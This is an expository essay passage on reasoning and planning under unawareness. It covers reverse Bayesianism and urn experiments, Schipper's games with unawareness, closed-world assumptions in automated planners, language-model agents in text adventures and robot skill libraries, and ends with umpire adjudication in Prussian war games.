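Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probabilities of new events, but deny that this is a serious limitation. They point out that in Savage's theory a person's starting probabilities have to be inferred from preferences, and that the new ones could be inferred the same way. The comparison is fair, but unlike a Bayesian, who needs starting probabilities only once, an unaware person needs new ones after every discovery, often with little experience to base them on.

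### Adding independence

Chakravarty and colleagues fill the gap by assuming what they call *act independence*, which means that what one action would lead to is statistically independent of what the others would lead to. The person then needs only the probability of each newly discovered result, and can calculate the rest.

If the hiker thinks the farmer would get her across with probability 0.9, she divides the probability of every old state in the ratio nine to one. The probability of s₁ is split into 0.27 and 0.03, and that of s₄ into 0.18 and 0.02. The method also works for a newly discovered link. Suppose someone was sure that a footbridge was open and thought an upstream ford equally likely to be passable or impassable. They then learn that there is a 0.2 probability that the bridge is closed. The probability of each old state falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the two new states, in which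 the bridge is closed, get 0.1 each.

Whether it is reasonable to assume independence depends on the actions. Chakravarty and colleagues think it likely to hold between groundwater contamination from fracking and a fire caused by importing liquefied gas. It doesn't hold between catching HIV from a shared needle and catching it from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. On the creek, high water might make both crossings impossible and also keep the farmer's boat on the bank. The hiker would then overestimate the farmer as a fallback if she applied 0.9 to the days when everything else fails. Without independence, she also needs to know how strongly the results are correlated.

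The correlation matters for fallback plans and bets, but not for a single choice between the ford and the farmer, because the expected utility of each depends only on the chances of its own outcomes. This makes parts of the theory hard to test, since a state specifies what every action would have led to and the hiker takes only one route. Chakravarty and colleagues report a related criticism by Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi, who showed that when someone discovers a new consequence, reverse Bayesianism makes no distinctive predictions about choices among the actions the person can really take.

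### When the ratios should change

Some discoveries show that a state previously thought possible is impossible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be fit next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being fit next month. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it rules out being fit next month and may end his career.

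| With the drug | Without it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| fit next month | fit next year | 0.5 | impossible |
| fit next year | fit next year | 0.5 | possible |
| never competes again | fit next year | not considered | possible |

Karni and colleagues change the rule so that it preserves ratios only among old states that are still possible. The new rule handles the example, but only one old state is still possible there, so there is no ratio to preserve. The athlete must work out the new probabilities from what he knows about addiction, and the model doesn't include that knowledge.

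The order of the discoveries also matters. If the athlete first learns only that the drug could end his career, he may still take it for the chance of competing next month. Once he learns that it would keep him from competing next month, taking it can't leave him better off than abstaining.

Philosophers have found cases in which every old state is still possible but the ratios between their probabilities should change. In an example by Anna Mahtani, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that coins of this kind always have a lion on the tails side. You give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that a few of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, reverse Bayesianism keeps heads and the lion equal, at 0.45 each. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.4.

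The old ratio would have survived if the consequences had been "heads" and "tails" from the beginning, with the lion and Stonehenge as two kinds of tails. A defender could say that the modeller should have described them this way, but that requires knowing which descriptions a future discovery will leave intact. Somebody who has never heard of the Stonehenge coins has no reason to prefer "tails" to "lion".

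Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a different problem, in which a new possibility changes the relative probabilities of old ones. You see your partner enter a friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, although you had already considered both, because the new idea changes how well an old explanation fits what you saw. Keeping the ratios you had just before the suggestion would therefore give the wrong answer. You could get the right one by going back to your beliefs before that evening, adding the party, and applying Bayes' rule to the visit again.

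### Testing the rule with urns

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on how people revise their probabilities after a surprise. In the first, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn and stated the probability of each prize. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but the students didn't know these numbers. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn, tipped its 15 balls into the first, and asked for the probabilities again. The new balls were worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others.

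A real surprise is hard to arrange without deceiving people. The experimenters told half of the groups that the urn contained exactly two prizes, and settled the payment for that urn before adding any balls. They warned the other groups that new balls might be added, and in those groups the surprise could affect the payment for the original urn.

Adding the new balls lowers the true probability of the 80-token prize by 0.08 and that of the 190-token prize by 0.12. On average, the students' estimates fell by 0.08 to 0.10 for the 80-token prize and by 0.11 to 0.14 for the 190-token prize, depending on the group. In three of the four groups, the ratio between the two estimates did not change systematically. In the group that was warned and then saw the 375-token balls, the ratio moved in one direction for 61 students and in the other for 29, although the average change was tiny.

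Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students gave the two known prizes a total probability of exactly one, leaving none for any other prize. They included 182 of the 193 students who had been warned. The warned students' answer may have been reasonable, because the warning was about balls that might arrive later.

In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns containing two to four colours. After every draw, they gave a probability for each colour seen so far and for any other colour. The ratios again showed no systematic change when a new colour appeared. But some of this agreement is weak evidence. In the first urn with four colours, the ratio stayed exactly the same in 126 of 252 comparisons after the fourth colour appeared, but in 93 of these the students hadn't changed any of their old estimates. Becker and colleagues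 suggest that a button for refilling the previous answers may partly explain the unchanged estimates.

The students also gave the new colour and any further unseen colours a larger total probability than they had just given to "any other colour". This is a common bias, in which a possibility seems more likely once someone describes its parts. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports that the students gradually stopped expecting new colours as the draws continued, but about a third still expected one after 30 draws.

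In the first experiment, keeping the ratio is correct because all the old balls are still in the urn. The result shows that people can apply the rule where it clearly holds. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published study, also covers situations where the rule may not hold. When a change of regime was possible, and old observations might no longer be relevant, participants eventually replaced their whole model instead of adding a new possibility to it. This behavior fits the athlete's case better than it fits the original rule.

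### Suspecting that something is missing

At every stage so far, the hiker has believed that her list was complete. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, model someone who suspects that their list is incomplete. They add a consequence, x, that means "none of the above", which brings Savage's catch-all into the construction of the states. With two actions and two known consequences, there are now 3² = 9 states, and only the original four can be fully described. If the person discovers a third consequence, x splits into that consequence and a new "none of the above", and the number of states rises to 4² = 16.

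The person can give a probability to discovering something, but nobody can offer x as a prize, because nobody would know what to hand over. Karni and Vierø therefore allow only bets that people can describe now and settle later. They add bets that pay out whatever the person discovers, if anything, to represent the person's attitude to the unknown. A low utility for x represents fear of the unknown, and a high one represents excitement.

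A discovery can make people think there is less left to find, or more. Each new region that explorers mapped left fewer to discover, while the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions that nobody could have asked before. Karni and Vierø's model allows for both but doesn't predict which will happen. It covers only unknown consequences, and they leave the anticipation of new actions to later work. Their hiker can therefore worry about an unnamed danger in the water, but she can't include an unnamed way across among her options.

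### Each player's own version of the game

Modeling unawareness in a game takes more than a longer list of actions, because players can be unaware of different things and can reason about what the others have missed. Harsanyi's method of treating uncertainty about whether a move is available as uncertainty about its payoff doesn't help, since it assumes that every player has thought of the move. The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory had eliminated surprise, which he considered the most powerful element in war.

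*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) builds on a framework that Schipper developed with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier. The analyst writes down one full game tree and several smaller trees, each made by deleting moves from the full one. For every point in the full tree, the analyst specifies which tree the player has in mind there. A player can choose only moves in that tree, and can't imagine anyone else considering a move outside it. A player with a larger tree can see which moves another player is unaware of, and use that to predict what the other player will do.

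In Schipper's first example, one player can do a job herself or delegate it to a second player, who has three possible moves. The first player is aware of only two of them. In the table, the players are a manager and a contractor, and all the payoffs except those in the last row are invented.

| What happens | Manager | Contractor | In the manager's tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does the work herself | 5 | 0 | yes |
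| She delegates, he does a careful job | 7 | 4 | yes |
| She delegates, he does a quick job | 6 | 6 | yes |
| She delegates, he keeps the deposit and leaves | 0 | 10 | no |

In the manager's tree, delegating is better than doing the work herself whatever the contractor does. She expects a quick job and a payoff of 6. The contractor, who has the full tree, keeps the deposit, so the manager gets 0. Both choose rationally given the tree each has in mind.

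After this, the manager's tree includes the fourth row. The next time they play, she predicts that he will keep the deposit, so she does the work herself. She can't keep her first model of the game after playing it, because acting on that model reveals the move it left out.

Schipper argues that this is a problem for the usual idea of an equilibrium. Economists often interpret an equilibrium as the pattern that players settle into after long experience with each other. Schipper (2017), in *Self-Confirming Games*, sets out a weak version of this idea with three conditions:

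- no player becomes aware of anything new while playing;
- each player's choices are optimal, given that player's beliefs, at every point they actually reach;
- those beliefs agree with everything the player observes.

Every ordinary finite game has an equilibrium that meets these conditions, but the manager's first game does not, because rational play inevitably reveals the missing move to her, which violates the first condition.

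### Where discovery stops

Schipper defines the *discovered version* of a game as one with the same moves and payoffs, but in which each player is now aware of everything they encountered in the last round. A *discovery process* starts with one game, specifies how the players would play every version of it, and moves from each version to its discovered version. A game is *self-confirming* if playing it leaves every player's view of it unchanged.

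Schipper proves that every discovery process reaches a self-confirming game. A finite tree has only finitely many versions, since they differ only in what each player has in mind at each point. Players never forget a move they have discovered, so the process can't return to a version it has left and must eventually stop changing. He also proves that there is always a process in which the players reason carefully about one another's rationality in every round and reach a self-confirming game with an equilibrium of the kind just described.

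The players can't plan this process, because anyone who could work out the best order for the discoveries would already be aware of them. Schipper therefore assumes that the players care only about the current round. The proof also relies on the analyst's full tree, which has complete rules. If the contractor could do something that isn't in that tree either, the process could appear to have finished and then start again.

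Players can reach a self-confirming game without discovering everything. In Schipper's second example, each player initially has a move that the other is unaware of. In the story, suppose the manager can offer the contractor a long contract after a careful job, which would be worth 12 to each of them. The contractor has never thought of this, so he compares 4 for a careful job with 10 for keeping the deposit, and keeps the deposit. The manager discovers that the contractor can do this and stops delegating.

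From then on she gets 5 and he gets 0 in every round, although both could get 12. He never learns about the contract, because he would have to do a careful job to learn about it, and she never gives him another job. She knows what he is missing and would benefit from telling him, but the game has no move that lets her do so.

A single mistake by the contractor in the first round would have changed the outcome. Suppose he does a careful job, though he thinks it is against his interest. The manager then offers the long contract, and he discovers that it exists. Since 12 is more than 10, he does careful jobs from then on, and she keeps delegating. Now she is the one who stays unaware forever, because nothing that happens between them will reveal that he could have kept the deposit.

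An observer who watched either pair for years would see stable behaviour and accurate predictions. The manager who never delegates correctly predicts what the contractor would do, and the one who always delegates correctly expects a careful job. But in both cases, somebody's model is missing an action that would change the prediction if circumstances changed. If the long contract were no longer available, the second manager would expect a careful or quick job and lose the deposit. Schipper thinks that in most real interactions, some players are probably unaware of some actions.

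### Making others aware, and looking for gaps

Sometimes a player can reveal a move by using it. Schipper takes the battle of the sexes and, instead of a dollar to burn, gives the woman the option of staying out for a payoff of 2. If the man knows that she could have stayed out, he can reason that she would hardly give up 2 unless she expected the 3 she gets from Bach, so he should choose Bach too. If he is unaware of this option, he can't draw that conclusion.

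When they play twice, she can therefore stay out in the first round to show him that the move exists. When she takes part in the second round, he infers that she will choose Bach. An analyst who looked only at the first round would see her settle for 2 and miss her reason for staying out.

A player who suspects that he is unaware of some actions can also try to discover them. In another of Schipper's examples, two players have the same interests, and the first can end the game at once for a payoff of 4. He also has a move that, as far as he knows, guarantees only 3. He is unaware that this move could let the other player make a better one later. If he believes that he knows all the available actions, he ends the game and never discovers the better move. If he suspects that the other player could do "something" after his move, the analyst can add a placeholder for it to the first player's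 game tree, with a payoff that represents what he expects from it. If that payoff is high enough, he tries the move and discovers what the other player can do.

The theory doesn't explain where the placeholder's payoff comes from. The modeller has to choose it, as with Karni and Vierø's utility for "none of the above", and whether the player explores depends on the value chosen.

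## Planning with a closed model in an open world

A person who suspects that a model is missing something can add a placeholder for it. A *classical planner*, the standard kind of automated planning program, works from a model without placeholders. The model lists the facts that are true in each state, and the planner treats anything unlisted as false, which is the closed-world assumption.

Suppose a household robot has to take Bob's mug from the office to the kitchen. Both rooms open onto a hall, where the robot is waiting. The initial state consists of five facts:

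- the robot is in the hall;
- the mug is in the office;
- the office door is open;
- the kitchen door is open;
- the gripper is empty.

The robot has three kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go from one room to the next | the robot is in the first room; the door between them is open | the robot is in the second room and no longer in the first |
| Pick up an object | the robot and the object are in the same room; the gripper is empty | the robot holds the object; the object is no longer in the room; the gripper is no longer empty |
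| Put down an object | the robot holds the object | the object is in the robot's room; the gripper is empty |

The planner soon finds a five-step plan: go to the office, pick up the mug, go back to the hall, go to the kitchen, and put the mug down.

### Four failures

The planner can miss a better plan if its model leaves out an available action. Bob is in the office and about to walk to the kitchen, and the robot could use its loudspeaker to ask him to take the mug. The model doesn't include asking as an action, so the robot makes the trip itself.

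An unlisted fact can also block the plan. If a chair is in the office doorway, the robot can't get in, but the preconditions for going from room to room don't mention chairs. This is an instance of the qualification problem.

Sometimes the planner reports that no plan exists when one does. Suppose the person who entered the facts didn't know whether the kitchen door was open, and left that line out. The planner then treats the door as not open, and no listed action opens doors. The robot can be in the hall or the office, and the mug can be in the hall, in the office or in the gripper, which makes six reachable states. None of them has the mug in the kitchen, so the planner reports that there is no plan, even though the door is actually open.

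Finally, an action can have indirect effects that the model omits, as with the spoon in the teacup. Bob was using the mug to hold down some papers, and they blow off the desk when the robot lifts the mug. The plan still achieves its goal, but if Bob asks for the papers next, the robot will look for them on the desk.

The robot discovers the chair when it reaches the doorway, and it may discover the missing papers later. It gets no sign of the other two mistakes, because the trip with the mug goes as predicted and the robot never moves after the false report that no plan exists.

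A model can omit objects as well as facts and actions. Weser, Off and Zhang (2010), in *HTN Robot Planning in Partially Observable Dynamic Environments*, point out that a service robot's planner can't use an object that isn't in its model. If Bob would be happy with any mug and there is an unlisted one in the hall, the robot will still go to the office for a listed one.

### Why planners assume closure anyway

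Suppose the robot has to put every mug in the flat into the dishwasher. A classical planner replaces this goal with one goal for each listed mug, so the job is finished when the robot has loaded all the listed mugs. If there may be unlisted mugs, the robot can load all the listed ones and still not know whether it has finished.

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, encountered this problem with a "softbot", a program that carries out tasks by issuing UNIX commands. They describe a second problem, needless searching. Suppose someone asks a softbot for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It contacts the airline and finds no such fare. Unless it knows that the airline's answer covers all the airline's flights, it has to try travel agents too. Some travel agents are listed in several directories under several phone numbers,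 so it may contact the same one repeatedly.

Without some form of closure, a planner can rarely conclude that something is absent, that a search is finished or that a goal is unreachable. The same closure can also lead it to false conclusions, as in the report about the kitchen door.

### Closing one part of the world at a time

Golden and colleagues didn't assume closure everywhere. They had their planner record where its information was complete, and called this *local closed-world information*. The planner keeps two databases. One contains facts that it knows to be true or false, and the other contains statements about which kinds of fact the first database covers completely. To find out whether something is true, the planner takes these steps:

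1. If the statement is in the first database, use the answer recorded there.
2. If it isn't, check whether the second database says that the first is complete for statements of this kind. If so, the statement is false.
3. Otherwise, the answer is unknown.

The UNIX command *ls -a* lists every file in a directory. After running it on a directory called /tex, the planner stores the names of the files it found, along with

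LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

which means that the first database contains every file f whose parent directory is /tex. The planner can now conclude that a file called "foo" isn't there. It couldn't have stored this as an ordinary fact for every absent file, because there are infinitely many possible names. In the flat, a robot that has searched one cupboard could likewise conclude that the cupboard contains no red mug, without drawing any conclusion about the other cupboards.

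The planner can also lose closure. If it has the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one of them, its information about the lengths is no longer complete. Moving in a file of unknown length also destroys closure, but moving a file out does not. Deleting every file gives the planner complete information about the directory's contents, even if its information was incomplete before. When making a plan, the planner checks whether a later step would destroy closure that another step needs.

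A planner can achieve a goal about all the files in a directory in two ways. If a single command acts on all of them, the planner can use it without knowing which files exist. Otherwise, it first lists the files, so that it knows there are no others, and then plans for each one.

Golden and colleagues tested the softbot with and without this method on two sets of file-handling problems. Nine of the 22 problems in the first set had no solution.

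| | Plans examined | Commands executed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, with local closure | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 solvable problems, with local closure | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 solvable problems, without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Local closure reduced the number of commands by a factor of 13 in the set with unsolvable problems, but only by a factor of 2.5 in the other set, as we would expect if closure is most useful for deciding when to give up. Without closure, the softbot kept running commands that might turn up something helpful. It also reached the 100-second limit on nine problems, so the table understates the difference.

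Etzioni, Golden and Weld (1997) later reported in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* that the method reduced the number of actions by a factor of a hundred. The method doesn't find every conclusion that the recorded information supports, but it found over 99% of those they wanted, in about two milliseconds each.

The method assumes that nothing changes without the planner's knowledge. If another user saves a file in /tex after the planner lists the directory, the planner will wrongly conclude that the file isn't there. The softbot partly dealt with this by giving its beliefs expiry dates. Local closure also applies only to facts, not actions, so a planner with a complete list of the files in a directory may still be missing commands it could use.

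### Looking, acting and planning again

When the robot finds the chair in the doorway, a simple remedy is to replan. The robot records that the doorway is blocked, and the planner searches again from the current state.

Replanning works only if the robot can still reach the goal. Golden and colleagues illustrate this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man has to open one of two doors without knowing which has the tiger behind it. There is a plan that is sure to succeed, since one door is the right one, but he can find out which only by opening one. Planning theorists usually call a planner *complete* if it finds a plan whenever there is one. This definition doesn't make sense when the planner has to act to get information and some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be undone.

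*Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) explains why a robot searching a damaged building for injured people can't avoid surprises by observing everything before it plans. Nobody knows how many people are inside, so the robot can't know when it has observed everything. Preparing a plan for every possibility fails for the same reason.

Their solution was the *open-world quantified goal*, which tells the planner what kind of object might turn up and what to do about it. The goal for the rescue robot contains these parts:

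- in every room, there may be people to find;
- a room is closed once the robot has looked for people in it;
- until then, assume that there is an injured person in the room;
- reporting an injured person earns a reward of 100.

When the robot detects a doorway, the system adds a room to the model and puts an imaginary casualty in it. The planner can then plan a route to the casualty as if it were real. It plans only as far as looking, because the later steps depend on what the robot sees. Once the robot has looked, the planner deletes the imaginary casualty and uses what the robot saw instead.

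Talamadupula and colleagues tested the system on a robot that had to deliver supplies to the end of a hallway by a deadline. The hallway had three rooms. Coloured boxes stood in for an injured person in the first room and a healthy person in the second, and the third had nobody in it. Over 16 runs, they varied the deadline, the reward, whether actions had a cost, and whether reporting casualties was optional.

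| Reporting casualties | Short deadline | Long deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Optional, with a reward | searches the first room, then drives on | searches all three rooms |
| Optional, without a reward | searches no rooms | searches no rooms |
| Compulsory | searches the first room, then finds no possible plan | searches all three rooms |

Whether actions had a cost made no difference in any of these conditions. When reporting was compulsory and the deadline short, there was no time to search the second room, so the planner found no plan that met all its goals. There were no more casualties to find, and driving straight on would have been enough, but the robot couldn't determine that without searching.

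Assuming a casualty in every room can also send the robot into too many rooms. Suppose that searching a room costs 30 and the chance of finding someone is 0.2. On the optimistic assumption the search is worth 100 – 30 = 70, but its expected value is 0.2 × 100 – 30 = –10. In general, the robot should search the set of rooms R that maximises

E[B(R)] – S(R)

where B(R) is the net benefit of the best plan it could make after the search, which depends on what it finds, and S(R) is the cost of the search. Talamadupula and colleagues give a formula of this kind but consider it impractical, because it requires probabilities that nobody has and a new optimal plan for every possible finding.

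These goals start with a closed world and open parts of it, which is the reverse of local closure. In both approaches, somebody has to specify the parts. The rescue robot has too little computing power to watch for everything, so it looks only for the kinds of things on a list, and it won't look for a gas leak if nobody has listed gas leaks.

### Finding out which facts matter

In the false report about the kitchen door, the planner failed because it lacked one fact, and asking about that fact would have helped. Off and Zhang (2011), in *Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning*, designed a model that determines what to ask.

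Their model can include statements that something is false. A statement with no variables is *open-ended* if the model implies neither the statement nor its negation. When the planner gets stuck, it looks at the preconditions of the actions that could come next and divides each one into a part it can derive and an open-ended part, which becomes the question to ask. For Bob's mug, the planner would return a partial plan that starts with picking up the mug, along with the question of whether the kitchen door is open.

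A planner may have several ways to fill a gap in its knowledge. Suppose a task requires a red mug, and the planner knows only that Bob has a mug. The planner can find out whether Bob's mug is red or whether there is another red mug. It can then compare the effort needed to use the available sources, such as a camera or a person.

The model also includes ways to rule out some questions, since having too many would be a problem. A modeller can state that an object is in at most one room at a time. If the mug is in the kitchen, the planner can then infer without looking that it isn't in the office. The modeller can also apply the closed-world assumption to only some relations. For example, it is reasonable to treat the list of which doors connect which rooms as complete, because it rarely changes, but not the list of which doors are open.

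Off and Zhang report no experiments, but we can infer from their design that it would have prevented the false report. It wouldn't have helped with the chair, because the planner queries only facts that appear in a precondition, and none of the preconditions mentions chairs. The planner also queries facts only when it can't find a plan, so it will use a long plan without checking whether some unknown fact would allow a shorter one.

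A planner can also choose a plan that is less likely to fail because of gaps in the model. *Planning in Incomplete Domains* describes a planner called DeFAULT, which tracks how missing details could make each plan fail. It found better plans than a similar planner that ignored the gaps and preferred short plans, and it scaled about as well to larger problems. Such a planner can prefer a route with fewer doorways, but only if the modeller has thought of obstructions and recorded that a doorway might have to be clear.

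### When any sentence is a possible action

All of these planners receive their list of actions from a person. In a *text adventure*, a computer game that describes each scene in words, players have to think of the actions themselves and type them as commands.

In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) introduced Jericho, a framework that lets programs play text adventures written for people. They estimate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. A game might recognise 100 million of these, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. They call a command *valid* if the game recognises it and it changes the game's state.

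Jericho can find the valid actions by trial and error. It starts with templates taken from the game, such as "put _ in _", and a list of the objects in the scene. It then takes these steps:

1. Save the game.
2. Fill the blanks in a template with objects from the list, and enter the command.
3. Check whether the game's internal record of objects and locations has changed. If so, add the command to the list of valid actions.
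4. Restore the saved game, and repeat with the next combination.

With 200 templates and ten objects, a single state could have as many as 20,000 commands to try. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) notes that producing the lists of valid actions makes the games run much more slowly. The lists are short, however, compared with the number of possible commands. The templates and vocabulary of *Zork I* allow 115 million commands, while *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (2025) gives an average of about 16 valid actions per step along a standard solution.

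Hausknecht and colleagues call the list a *handicap*, in the sporting sense of an allowance that makes the game easier. Finding valid actions is one of the main difficulties for human players, who can't see the game's internal records. The list can miss a command that changes only a variable outside the record of objects, and it leaves out commands that only provide information, such as examining a letter.

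In the paper's experiments on 32 games, the list of valid actions helped. A program that chose from the list earned 10.7% of the available points on average. A similar program that used the list only in training, and had to build its own commands from templates, earned 6.1%. A third program, which had no such aids and no practice at the games, earned 4.9%.

Researchers still give agents lists of valid actions. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs its agent to choose only from Jericho's valid actions and warns that anything else will fail. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object that this hides part of the difficulty. In a set of simple cooking games, the small language model Qwen3-8B scored 18% without help, about 30% when given command templates, and 39% when given the valid actions at each step.

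Cui and colleagues tested many language models without giving them a list of available actions. The best models got nearly full marks in games that researchers had generated to train AI systems. Jericho's 54 games, written to entertain people, were much harder. A later revision of the study includes scores for two models from autumn 2026.

| Jericho games | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
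| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% |
| Written solutions to the games | 58.2% | 95.8% |

The written solutions show that lack of time explains only part of the gap. Remembering solutions also raised the models' scores. At the start of *Zork I*, a summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included "I know the classic walkthrough". Earlier models also started from remembered solutions, but they tended to get lost after an unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra usually recovered.

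Finding commands that the game accepts is no longer the main difficulty. Cui and colleagues studied five strong models that reason before they answer, all somewhat older than the two in the table. Only 6.9% of the models' commands produced an error message, but in about half of their games they began repeating the same few actions. They often detected that a command had failed without identifying the rule behind the failure, and continued with a bad plan.

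### Robots that write their own skills

Early robot planners based on language models mostly turned open suggestions back into a closed list. In 2022 Wenlong Huang and colleagues had a language model write household plans in ordinary words, then replaced each step with the most similar action that the simulator allowed. A suggestion to ask Bob for the mug might have become "walk to Bob". In SayCan, which Google researchers presented the same year, a robot had a fixed set of skills and chose the one with the highest value of

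P(skill | instruction) × P(success | skill, state)

The language model supplied the first factor, how useful the skill would be as the next step. The second factor came from the robot's training and measured whether the robot could carry out the skill in its current situation. This reduced the number of impossible plans, but the robot could never do anything outside its set of skills. Another Google system from 2022, Code as Policies, used a language model to write short programs that combined existing functions for seeing and moving into new actions.

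Newer systems save and reuse programs that work. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes a system called RATs, in which a robot sets itself tasks and practises them. When a task succeeds, the system extracts reusable pieces of code and stores each one with its preconditions and expected effects, adding its own entries to the planner's table. A new skill starts out as "experimental". It becomes "verified" after at least three uses if it has worked at least half the time, and "deprecated" after at least ten uses if it has worked no more than a fifth of the time. The system also records and diagnoses failures. A verified skill may still fail in half of its uses, so its listed effects are more like forecasts than fixed rules.

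*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) compares many systems that build libraries of skills, some from recorded failures and others from demonstrations or simulated practice. RATs adds actions to its library during practice but freezes the library before testing, so the robot then plans from a closed list again.

Revision can greatly improve such programs. In *ReSkill* (2026), an agent writes and revises programs for a robot arm. The final versions succeeded in 282 of 337 attempts at ten simulated tasks, an average of 83.6% per task. The first versions averaged 30.0%, though on a different set of test layouts. The 83.6% is also somewhat inflated, because *ReSkill* reports the version of each program that did best on the layouts used to measure it.

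How much of this code is new depends on the model. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave several models a library of skills and compared their programs with the library line by line. New code made up 24% of the lines written by Claude Opus 5, 12% of those by Claude Fable 5.1, and 4% to 7% of those by four other models, including GPT-6 Astra. Most of what these robots did therefore came from actions people had already listed.

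A stored skill can also hurt a robot's performance. *HexaShell* (2026) compared 1,020 robot episodes with and without a library of skills. In 234 of them, the robot succeeded with the skills but failed without them, and in 37 it succeeded without the skills but failed with them.

Tests of software agents show that writing a skill is much easier than writing a useful one. A skill here is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can open when it needs them. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people had written and selected raised the success rates of three agents by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When the same agents wrote their own skills and used only those, their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found that grading problems accounted for some of the benefit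 of the human-written skills, but leaving out the affected results reduced the average gain only from 17.6 to 15.3 points. In *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), agents doing financial tasks scored 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with skills they had written themselves and 0.528 with human-written ones. The human-written skills helped most where they contained tested programs for the calculations.

The agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills before they tried the tasks, so the skills could contain only what the models already believed. Testing the skills makes a large difference. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent repeatedly tests and revises its skills, and also revises the procedure it uses to do this. With the revised procedure, it reached a success rate of 60.7% on *SkillsBench*, higher than with the human-written skills. With the original procedure, it reached 55.9%. The revised procedure accepts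 a correction only if a new attempt makes progress on the problem it was meant to solve. Mentioning the problem in the new instructions isn't enough.

This kind of testing works well for the chair in the doorway, because a failed attempt shows that something needs correcting. It doesn't help when the model lacks the option of asking Bob, because fetching the mug still succeeds. RATs has a component that proposes skills before any task calls for them, so it could in principle propose asking Bob. That skill would then have to be tested in use like any other.

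## War games: consequences decided by rules or by an umpire

Officers can't test a battle plan by fighting the battle first, so a war game needs another way to decide what each move leads to. War gamers call this *adjudication*. They have tried both fixed rules and human judgement, often for the same kind of battle.

### From tables to umpires

The Prussian army adopted an early war game, or *Kriegsspiel*, in 1812. In 1824 the inventor's son, Georg von Reisswitz, added topographical maps, dice and tables of combat results. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes how two teams of officers sat in separate rooms and handed written orders to an umpire. When troops fought, dice and a table determined the result, based on factors such as the number and type of troops, the range and the terrain. In this *rigid* game, the tables serve as the consequence function.

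Rigid rules can be applied without dice. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) gives the example of a naval gun that fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting. The umpire can award 25 hits every time or leave the number to chance, which will usually produce between 17 and 33 hits.

In 1873 Klemens Meckel, a veteran of the Franco-Prussian War, listed what was wrong with the rigid game. In his example, three Red platoons attack two well-placed Blue platoons across open ground. If Red loses a third of its men on the way, it arrives with the strength of two platoons and, under the rules, still has a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this unrealistic because Red's morale would suffer long before it had lost so many men. The calculation treated the whole attack as a single step. The tables also slowed the game and left an experienced umpire little chance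 to pass on what he knew about war.

Meckel's solution was to have the umpire review the situation after each round and choose which column of the table to use, lowering Red's chances from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest" as its losses mounted. This solved the problem with the platoons but, as Schuurman points out, slowed an already slow game.

In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, dropped the dice, tables and detailed rules from Kriegsspiel. In his *free* version, the umpire decided the result of each fight as he saw fit and explained his reasons afterwards. Verdy took the idea from staff rides, exercises in which officers command imaginary troops across real countryside. His own club had played much this way nearly 20 years earlier, and Meckel remarked that players of the old game had long been "emancipating themselves from the rules". Most later German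 war games were free, but they needed very good umpires, and some writers advised regimental officers to keep to the rigid game.

### One unlisted move in three games

Suppose Blue's two platoons hold a trench in a low meadow beside a stream. Instead of attacking, Red sends a corporal upstream to pay a miller to open his sluice gates and flood the trench.

The rigid game has rules for moving and fighting but none for dealing with millers, so the transition function is undefined for this move. The umpire can forbid the move, which amounts to a closed-world assumption, or let the corporal go and rule that nothing happens. He can also make up a rule, but then the game is no longer rigid.

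An umpire in Verdy's game can rule at once. He might decide that the miller accepts the money, the water takes two hours to rise, and Blue then has to leave the trench. Another umpire might decide that the miller warns Blue. Both rulings are reasonable, and nothing in the game determines which is right.

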